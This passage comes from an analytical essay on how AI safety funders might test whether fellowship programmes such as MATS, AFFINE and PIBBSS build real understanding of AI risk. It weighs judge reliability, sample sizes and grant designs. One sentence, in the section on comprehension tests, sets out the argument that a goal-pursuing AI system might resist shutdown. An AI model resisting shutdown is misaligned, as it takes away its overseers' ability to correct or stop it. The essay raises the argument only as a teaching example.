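One way round this is to judge how well someone argues. For *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) collected 951 short critiques of positions in philosophy, politics, AI safety and other subjects without agreed answers. Experts rated each critique on several qualities, including how central its target was to the position, how successfully it attacked that target, and whether its claims were correct. The premise is that people who disagree about whether a moral theory is true can often agree on whether an objection to it is good.

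One example is an argument that tries to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie ought to marry Madeline. Two of the critiques say that this argument fails. The first mistakenly objects that the opening premise already contains an "ought", when that premise only reports what someone believes. Three raters gave it overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. The second objects that the claim that all her beliefs are true is a moral claim in disguise, since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to. The same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. Since both critiques conclude that the argument fails, the raters can't have been marking that conclusion.

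A funder could test understanding by giving each mentee a page arguing that some research agenda will prevent a catastrophe, or that AI poses little danger, and asking for the strongest objection. Cooper and colleagues found that rating a short critique took 5 to 15 minutes. Mentees would soon learn the standard objections to familiar positions, so someone would have to write pages arguing for new positions for every round.

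It is less certain how well raters would agree about AI safety. Emery Cooper rated all but five of the critiques, and only some have a second rating. According to Epoch AI, the dataset has since grown to 1,461 arguments with 2,140 expert ratings, which is still only about three ratings for every two arguments. The Aunt Dahlia example is also a matter of logic, whereas an objection to a threat model often depends on a guess about how future AI systems will behave. Two examiners with different guesses could accept the same logic and still disagree about whether the objection succeeds.

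Another approach is to ask mentees to argue for a view they reject. The economist Bryan Caplan has called this an ideological Turing test: you pass if people who hold the view can't tell your statement of it from one of their own. A mentee who expects catastrophe would explain why many researchers don't, and some of those researchers would mark the answer. The examiners' bias does no harm, because they are judging how well the mentee states their own view. The test would identify mentees who have heard only one side. But it measures knowledge of other people's views, and someone could pass without being able to say what their own project is for. An AI model would also do well on the test, so mentees would have to take it under supervision.

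The physicists' method could work for a narrower purpose, testing whether mentees have understood what they have read. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on an argument's premises. For example, the argument that a capable AI system might resist being shut down depends only on the system pursuing some goal and being less likely to achieve it once switched off. The system need not fear death or enjoy power. A test-builder could ask a few hundred mentees to explain such arguments in their own words, turn the common mistakes into multiple-choice options, and keep only the questions that sceptics and believers answered in the same way. Nobody seems to have built such a test for AI risk. It would be quick to mark and fair to dissenters, but it would not assess research strategy.

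### How far judges agree

Everything else on the list has to be judged by someone. Chan collected one senior researcher's early and later ratings, on a ten-point scale, of how promising 60 junior researchers were. The average change was only 0.05 points, so the senior researcher had not become noticeably harsher or kinder. But the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, so if they were roughly normally distributed, nearly half of the juniors' ratings changed by more than a point. The two juniors who did best were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average".

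This is more reassuring if the ratings varied widely between juniors. If they had a standard deviation of two points on both occasions, the early and late ratings would correlate at about 0.77. If it was only one point, the correlation would be about 0.06. Some of the changes must also reflect juniors who really did improve or disappoint. But one person rated the same people both times, and two different judges would probably agree less.

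Reviewers of research grants often agree very little. Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH applications*, asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications for medical research. Two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of two different applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, so the reviewers were comparing good applications with one another, and they would surely have agreed more if some had been terrible. Anyone assessing mentees on a selective fellowship faces the same difficulty, because the programme has already turned away nearly all the clearly weak applicants.

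The closest evidence from AI safety comes from *TASTE*, in which Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether AI models can judge research proposals. For comparison, ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5. When one researcher preferred the first of two proposals, a researcher from another pair agreed 53 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

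The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Across all comparisons, agreement after discussion was 49 per cent, slightly lower than before. Among preferences about which a researcher was now strongly confident, agreement with people outside the pair was 68 per cent, but fewer than a fifth of the comparisons met this standard. The higher figure is weak support for letting examiners confer, because a funder can't leave out four-fifths of a programme's mentees the way Baig and colleagues could leave out the proposals that nobody felt sure about.

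Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17 per cent of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9 per cent one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Better preparation would prevent many of these disagreements. But in 23 per cent they had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, and in 21 per cent they weighed importance, novelty and the chance of success differently. Disagreements of these last two kinds divide the field, so training the examiners would not remove them. The proposals all came from one AI system, which may have made them more alike, and so harder to rank, than plans by 30 different mentees.

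A funder can't yet rely on AI to do the marking. The best model Baig and colleagues tested chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, on pairs for which they estimated human accuracy at 77 per cent. Most of the other models did no better than chance. Yet MATS applicants got excellent marks for research taste with AI's help, which suggests that a polished evaluation can earn a high mark even if it reflects little judgement.

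Structured interviews predict job performance better than unstructured ones. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers against a written standard. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett et al., 2022) puts the correlation with later job performance at 0.42 for structured interviews, the highest of the selection methods compared, and 0.19 for unstructured ones. A funder who wants to interview mentees should therefore write the questions and the marking scheme before the interviews.

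Even a correlation of 0.42 means that interview scores account for only about 18 per cent of the variation in job performance. MATS's application data predicted mentors' ratings about as well. Employers can check their interviews against how people later perform in the job. Funders have no comparable check on assessments of understanding, because a mentee's next supervisor may mostly notice how well the mentee runs experiments.

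An examiner who interviews a mentee for half an hour and then gives separate marks for threat models and strategy might base both marks on one overall impression, as MATS's mentors mostly did with their four ratings. A funder could prevent this by having a different person give each mark.

### How many judges a fair mark needs

Averaging marks from more judges makes the result more reliable, meaning that more of the variation in marks comes from real differences between mentees and less from the judges' errors. Reliability is the share of the variation that comes from those real differences. If one judge's marks have a reliability of r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average of k judges' marks a reliability of kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.4, the reliability is 0.57 for two judges, 0.73 for four and 0.8 for six.

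Whether a reliability of 0.4 is realistic depends on the task. If marks are normally distributed, it means two judges rank a pair of mentees in the same order about 63 per cent of the time. The safety researchers' 53 per cent corresponds to a reliability of only about 0.1, and the 68 per cent they reached when confident corresponds to a little over 0.5. Reviewers of ICLR papers are nearer the bottom of this range. A structured interview might do better than any of these, but nobody has measured how well two examiners agree about a mentee's threat model.

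The formula assumes that judges make independent mistakes. If all four come from the same circle and share a low opinion of some research agenda, their marks will agree and look very reliable, but will be unfair to the mentee who works on it. A funder worried about conformity should therefore choose judges who disagree about AI risk, and accept that their marks will look less consistent.

MATS's test of research taste also shows that a consistent test can predict mentors' choices poorly. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports that the test's two parts correlated at 0.64. By the same formula, the whole test has a reliability of about 0.78, as good as five judges at 0.4. Yet when an applicant whom mentors chose was compared with one they didn't, the chosen applicant had the higher score only 63 per cent of the time. MATS's policy test did worse still, since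 chosen and rejected applicants had the same average mark, though that comparison rests on only 16 chosen applicants out of the 82 who took it.

A funder cares more about a programme's average mark than about any one mentee's, and averaging cancels out some of the errors in individual marks. But programmes are small, and with 30 mentees in each of two programmes, the averages must differ by about 0.7 standard deviations for a test to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. (This is 2.8 × √(2/30), where 2.8 comes from the usual significance level and the 80 per cent.) With a difference that large, the typical mentee in the better programme would outscore about three-quarters of those in the other. To detect a difference of 0.3 standard deviations, which might still be well worth paying for, the funder would need about 175 mentees from each programme.

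Judges' errors make this worse because they increase the spread of marks but not of actual understanding. The next table shows how large the gap in actual understanding must be, in standard deviations of that understanding, when each programme has 30 mentees.

| Reliability of one judge | Reliability of two | Reliability of four | Gap needed with one judge | Gap needed with four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
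| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

These figures assume that the same judges mark both programmes without knowing which programme each mentee attended. If each programme supplied its own judges, one panel could be stricter than the other, and that alone could create a gap in marks, however many mentees there were.

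A funder could also test mentees when they arrive and again when they leave, as Hake's teachers did. This would separate what a programme taught from whom it admitted, although mentees may do better the second time because they know what to expect. If the two marks correlate at 0.5, the funder could detect an average improvement of about half a standard deviation in a programme with 30 mentees. Testing twice doesn't make it easier to compare two programmes, because at that correlation improvements vary from person to person as much as the marks do.

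Most funders therefore can't make fine distinctions between programmes, but they may not need to. When a confident judge had scored two proposals at least two points apart, the safety researchers agreed 83 per cent of the time, though there were fewer than 20 such pairs. Judges would probably also agree about a mentee who can't give any reason why AI might be dangerous. If half the mentees in one programme of 30 failed a test that basic, and 15 per cent failed in another, a funder would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A supervised ten-minute conversation with each member of one MATS cohort would show whether Habryka's "half" was roughly right for that cohort.

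## Ways of writing understanding into a grant

A funder who wants programmes to take understanding seriously has at least six options, from adding a question to the renewal form to paying trusted people for years without output targets. The hours below are rough estimates for a programme with 40 mentees applying for renewal. "Expert" means someone who can judge a threat model or a research plan.

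| Design | Who assesses | Expert hours | How it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the programme what it does about understanding | The programme itself; a grantmaker reads the answer | 1–2 | Good prose about workshops that few people attend |
| Pay for time and staff to teach it | Nobody tests mentees; a grantmaker checks the spending | 120 of teaching, 2–3 of checking | Mentees stay away, or the teacher's own grasp is weak |
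| Interview a random sample before renewal | Two outside examiners | 35 | Coaching, and examiners who reward their own views |
| Give understanding a weight in a score | The same two examiners for every programme | 35 | An arbitrary weight decides the result |
| Make it a threshold | Examiners, with a second panel for close cases | 7 for a basic check, 70 for a demanding one | A small error costs a good programme its grant |
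| Fund trusted people for years | A grantmaker and the applicants' former colleagues | 60 at the start, few afterwards | Money goes to friends, or to people who coast |

### Asking, paying and interviewing

A question on the form would at least prevent misunderstandings like that of Leventov, who asked MATS for strategy teaching that it was mostly providing already. But programmes will try to give the answer they think the funder wants. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that applicants may exaggerate, and may go to great lengths to follow a suggestion the grantmaker hardly cared about. Within a round or two, most programmes would probably have a strategy workshop, whether or not mentees attended it. It would be better to ask how many hours mentees spent on this kind of teaching and what the programme cut to make room for it.

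A funder can pay for teaching without measuring what mentees learn. The 120 hours would let five groups of eight meet an expert for two hours a week over 12 weeks. Paying for teaching makes sense if mentees lack time or good teachers, but not if they would rather run experiments, and the low interest in MATS's workshops suggests they would. A longer fellowship has the same weakness, because mentees can spend the extra weeks on their papers.

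Interviews give the funder evidence from the mentees themselves. After the cohort finishes, the funder picks 12 mentees at random, so that the programme can't choose those who interview best. Two examiners spend 45 minutes with each mentee and 15 minutes marking, a total of 24 hours between them. Writing the questions and marking scheme takes perhaps another ten hours. If individual marks out of ten have a standard deviation of two points, the average of the 12 will be within about 1.1 points of the programme's average 19 times in 20. Interviewing 24 mentees would only narrow that to 0.8 points.

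If the interview marks have no fixed consequence for funding, the programme has less reason to coach mentees for the interviews, and the grantmaker can consider the marks alongside everything else. But the grantmaker can also ignore them, which a set weight or threshold would prevent.

### Two programmes compared

Suppose programme A places 80 per cent of its mentees and averages 4 out of 10 for understanding, while programme B places 55 per cent and averages 8. A funder who looks only at placements prefers A, but one who requires an average of at least 5 for understanding rejects A and funds B.

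The funder can combine the two measures by converting placement rates to marks out of ten, which gives A 8 and B 5.5. If understanding has a weight of w and placement has a weight of 1 − w, A scores 8 − 4w and B scores 5.5 + 2.5w. B scores higher than A when w is more than 2.5 ÷ 6.5, or about 38 per cent.

Now suppose the examiners are wrong by one point about each programme, which is roughly the error to expect from 12 interviews.

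| Mark for A | Mark for B | Weight above which B wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 38% |
| 3 | 9 | 29% |
| 5 | 7 | 56% |
| 5 | 9 | 38% |
| 3 | 7 | 38% |

A funder who gave understanding a weight of 40 per cent would therefore choose B if the marks were correct, but small marking errors could lead it to choose A. Errors of this size could change the choice at any weight between 29 and 56 per cent. The last two rows show that a panel equally harsh or generous to both programmes does not change which one has the higher weighted score.

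Under a threshold, a panel that is one point too generous to everyone can do damage, because A then gets 5 and passes, and the funder presumably prefers it for its placements. A programme that placed everyone and averaged 4.9 would also lose to one that placed nobody and averaged 5.

Placement rates also vary by chance. If each programme had 40 mentees, the observed difference of 25 percentage points could plausibly reflect a true difference of anywhere from 5 to 45. With the understanding marks fixed at 4 and 8, the weight on understanding at which B wins would then fall anywhere between 11 and 53 per cent. Placement rates, though the harder measure, therefore add about as much uncertainty as the understanding marks.

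The choice of scale matters even more. A funder might reasonably decide that no serious programme places fewer than 50 per cent or more than 90 per cent, and spread the ten points over that range. A would then get 7.5 for placement and B 1.25, and B would win only if the weight on understanding were above 61 per cent.

For this reason, a funder would do better to start from the trade-off than from a percentage. B is the better choice if four points of understanding are worth more than 25 percentage points of placement. In a cohort of 40, choosing B means giving up two and a half jobs for each point on the funder's scale. A funder who thinks engineers do useful work under good direction would probably refuse that trade for a course that trains engineers, but might accept it for a fellowship meant to produce research leads.

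A threshold is easier to defend if the funder sets it very low. Instead of requiring an average of 5, it could require that no more than a quarter of mentees fail a ten-minute conversation about why AI might be dangerous. One examiner could see all 40 mentees in about seven hours. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that his job was to look for whatever might make him say no the fastest, and a basic check like this could find it quickly. It wouldn't distinguish an adequate programme from an excellent one, so programmes comfortably above the threshold would have no reason to keep improving. That may be an advantage if the funder mainly fears that programmes will neglect understanding, and doesn't want them to sacrifice everything else for it.

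### Programmes without output targets

A funder can also choose people it trusts to run a programme, pay them for several years and leave them alone. It then assesses those people once, instead of repeatedly assessing their mentees. In 60 hours, a grantmaker could read what they have written, talk to them at length and call a dozen former colleagues. The biologists funded by HHMI had a similar arrangement, though they eventually faced a review.

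The obvious danger of funding thinking without output targets is that donors will base their trust on friendship. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, Habryka and Austin Chen, who founded the grants platform Manifund, discuss why rich donors often create a family office. The donors can't tell which strangers would handle their money honestly, so they hire somebody they already know well. Donors who fund thinking have a similar problem, because from a distance a director who is thinking hard looks much like one who is coasting.

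AFFINE, a seminar on the theory of alignment, comes close to this design. It brought 30 people to a chateau in the Czech countryside from 28 April to 28 May 2026. AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) asked for $179,520 to run the month, or about $6,000 per participant, and up to $1.6 million to keep around ten of them for another 11 months. The organisers did not expect any promising research in that time. They would be disappointed mainly if the seminar did not produce people who deeply understood the problem, so they had in effect made understanding their core criterion before they began.

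An unnamed private funder paid for the seminar. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had also given AFFINE $79,000 of Jaan Tallinn's money in 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design*. Both grants are small compared with what the largest programmes receive.

Removing the output targets did not immediately change how participants behaved. *AFFINE a retrospective* says that the organisers told participants nobody would judge them on output, but participants didn't believe it and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. One participant remembers a compulsory session, halfway through, at which the organisers told everyone to stop because they were concentrating far too much on producing something to show. The organisers think participants finally changed when told outright to pursue ambitious theory that nobody could make much progress on in a month.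 If people on a month's retreat with no targets behave like this, mentees who know that a funder may interview them will surely try to guess what the examiners want.

The organisers' real aim was to free participants to think without regard to output. They say they can't measure this, but they believe they achieved it, and as evidence they mention how many whiteboards people filled. They also give participants' ratings, but warn that "the numbers don't matter". On average, participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10 and its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6. But a large change in someone's model isn't necessarily an improvement. Twelve interviews at $150 an hour would have added about $5,000, or 3 per cent, to the seminar's budget.

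Johannes Mayer, an alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection before the seminar. He thought the proposal contained no model of how to make someone good at alignment research. When he tried to teach people himself, they escaped into easier problems or into studying mathematics, because the path through a textbook is at least clear. Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, replied that people should first get the existing problem into their heads. He would try to teach research skills later, but didn't expect most participants to acquire them. Mayer thought the project worth doing anyway and became one of its mentors. His objection also applies to a funder's test, because examiners who give high marks for knowing the literature will reward the kind of study he regards as an escape.

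Iliad, which promotes applied mathematics in alignment, teaches more conventionally. Its Intensive lasts about four weeks and has 20 one-day modules, on subjects from reinforcement learning to AI systems that debate each other. Iliad admitted 16 of 40 applicants in April 2026 and had about 15 researchers preparing the materials. Students do problem sheets, which are much easier to mark than a threat model. According to Iliad's *Announcing*, excellent performance on the course can lead to a place on its research fellowship, so Iliad already rewards students for what they have learned.

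But the course teaches mostly mathematical understanding, and Iliad chooses applicants by their estimated strength in mathematics. A student could do every problem sheet perfectly without being able to explain how a catastrophe might happen, although the first module introduces the alignment problem. Iliad names no funder and gives no results in its introduction to the course, but it promises to publish the April curriculum and a reflection on how the month went.

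PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, has more established funding. It pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and philosophy with AI safety mentors for about three months. In April 2025 it received three grants totalling $1,686,290 for its summer fellowship, on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*. Good Ventures is the foundation that supplies most of Coefficient Giving's money, so the field's largest funder does support speculative research. The Cooperative AI Foundation pays for a separate track, described in *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers*.

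However, when PIBBSS advertised its 2026 winter fellowship, it described its success in the usual way, by where its alumni had gone. It said that more than 73 had taken roles in government, AI safety labs, academia and independent research, including at Anthropic, Oxford and Harvard. Funders may have seen a different account. *PIBBSS Research Residency 2026* announced a six-week residency in mathematical alignment research, planned by PIBBSS and Iliad. Its target outcome was for residents to secure philanthropic funding afterwards. A grant is as easy to check as a job, but it shows only that a grantmaker was persuaded to fund the resident.

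### Who would do the assessing

The usual objection to this is that funders don't have the staff. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026), a managing director at Coefficient Giving, writes that a new AI grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If the team hires one person fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. Some organisations that Coefficient rates highly are short of money only because their renewals are waiting in a queue.

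A grantmaker who allocates $30 million a year over 1,700 working hours allocates almost $18,000 an hour. If they spent 35 hours interviewing mentees, about $600,000 in other grants would have to wait. An outside examiner paid $150 an hour could do the same interviews for about $5,000. The shortage of grantmakers' time is therefore a strong reason for them not to do the interviews themselves, but it does little to justify skipping the interviews altogether.

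The extra work would also burden some funders much more than others. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 226 public grants by Coefficient Giving in 2025 and 70 staff working on AI safety, which is over 500 staff hours per grant. The average is about 150 hours for the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about seven for Manifund, which made 234 grants with one full-time employee. These averages are crude, because Coefficient's staff do much besides assessing applications, and the other two funders rely on people who aren't on their staff. Still, 35 hours of interviews per grant would increase Coefficient's average by about 7 per cent and make Manifund's almost six times as large.

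Some people doubt that the shortage is so bad. One commenter estimated that there was one grantmaker for every 28 people working full-time on AI safety, and thought a grantmaker should be able to handle more than that, especially as many grants are renewals. A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that the ratio leaves out everyone who could join the field if they had funding, and that finding them takes much longer than approving a renewal. The same grantmaker said that some renewals go through very quickly. A new criterion would slow down these quick renewals, which may include the established programmes that critics most want examined.

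Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, pointed out that the fund hires people temporarily to investigate for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. He argued that either this works, in which case Coefficient could do it too, or it does harm and should stop. Muehlhauser replied that his new hires would spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders, which takes far more time and context than responding to applications. That is a fair answer about founders, but interviewing mentees against a written marking scheme is a narrow job that needs little knowledge of a funder's strategy, so it seems well suited to temporary staff. Another commenter noted that funders in other fields routinely use part-time outside reviewers, but admitted that independent ones might be hard to find in AI safety.

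At 35 hours each, the 17 programmes in the 2026 audit would need only about 600 hours of work in total, or roughly four months of one person's time. Finding examiners whom both funders and programmes trust would be harder, because the people best able to judge a threat model often mentor on these programmes or work for organisations that hire from them.

Coefficient is already training some potential assessors. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes fellows working as junior grantmakers, with at least one individual meeting a week. Over 12 weeks, that takes at least 12 hours of a senior person's time per fellow, which is a small amount if the fellow stays in grantmaking. Applicants can show that they know the field through co-authored papers, relevant degrees, earlier mentorship programmes or jobs at safety organisations. So Coefficient chooses its potential assessors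 partly by the same outcomes whose value they would have to question, though it also looks for critical thinking and good judgement.

Funders may soon have much more grant spending to assess. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, and Canelakes (2026) reports in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that the company's employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock. The company would add roughly $53 billion in matching shares, and has put about $74 billion more into a fund of its own. The seven co-founders have also pledged 80 per cent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but their pledges aren't binding. All these sums depend on the share price, and nobody has said how much will go to AI safety, let alone to training.

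The money won't arrive at once, because many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). The article also cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. If 1 per cent of that went to field-building, the field would get $370 million a year, more than twice what Coefficient's capacity-building team gave in the year before its 2026 call. If there were still only the same few grantmakers, funders could easily afford $5,000 for a set of interviews, but grantmakers' time would be even scarcer.

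Many of the new donors will be individuals with no staff to investigate programmes. An engineer deciding where to give $50,000 will probably look at a programme's website and find a placement rate. If a large funder paid for interviews and published the results, all these donors could use them at no extra cost. But a programme that did badly would have to explain its results to every donor. An unfashionable programme should find it easier to survive one funder's poor opinion when there are many independent donors, but it would lose most of that protection if they all relied on the same two examiners.
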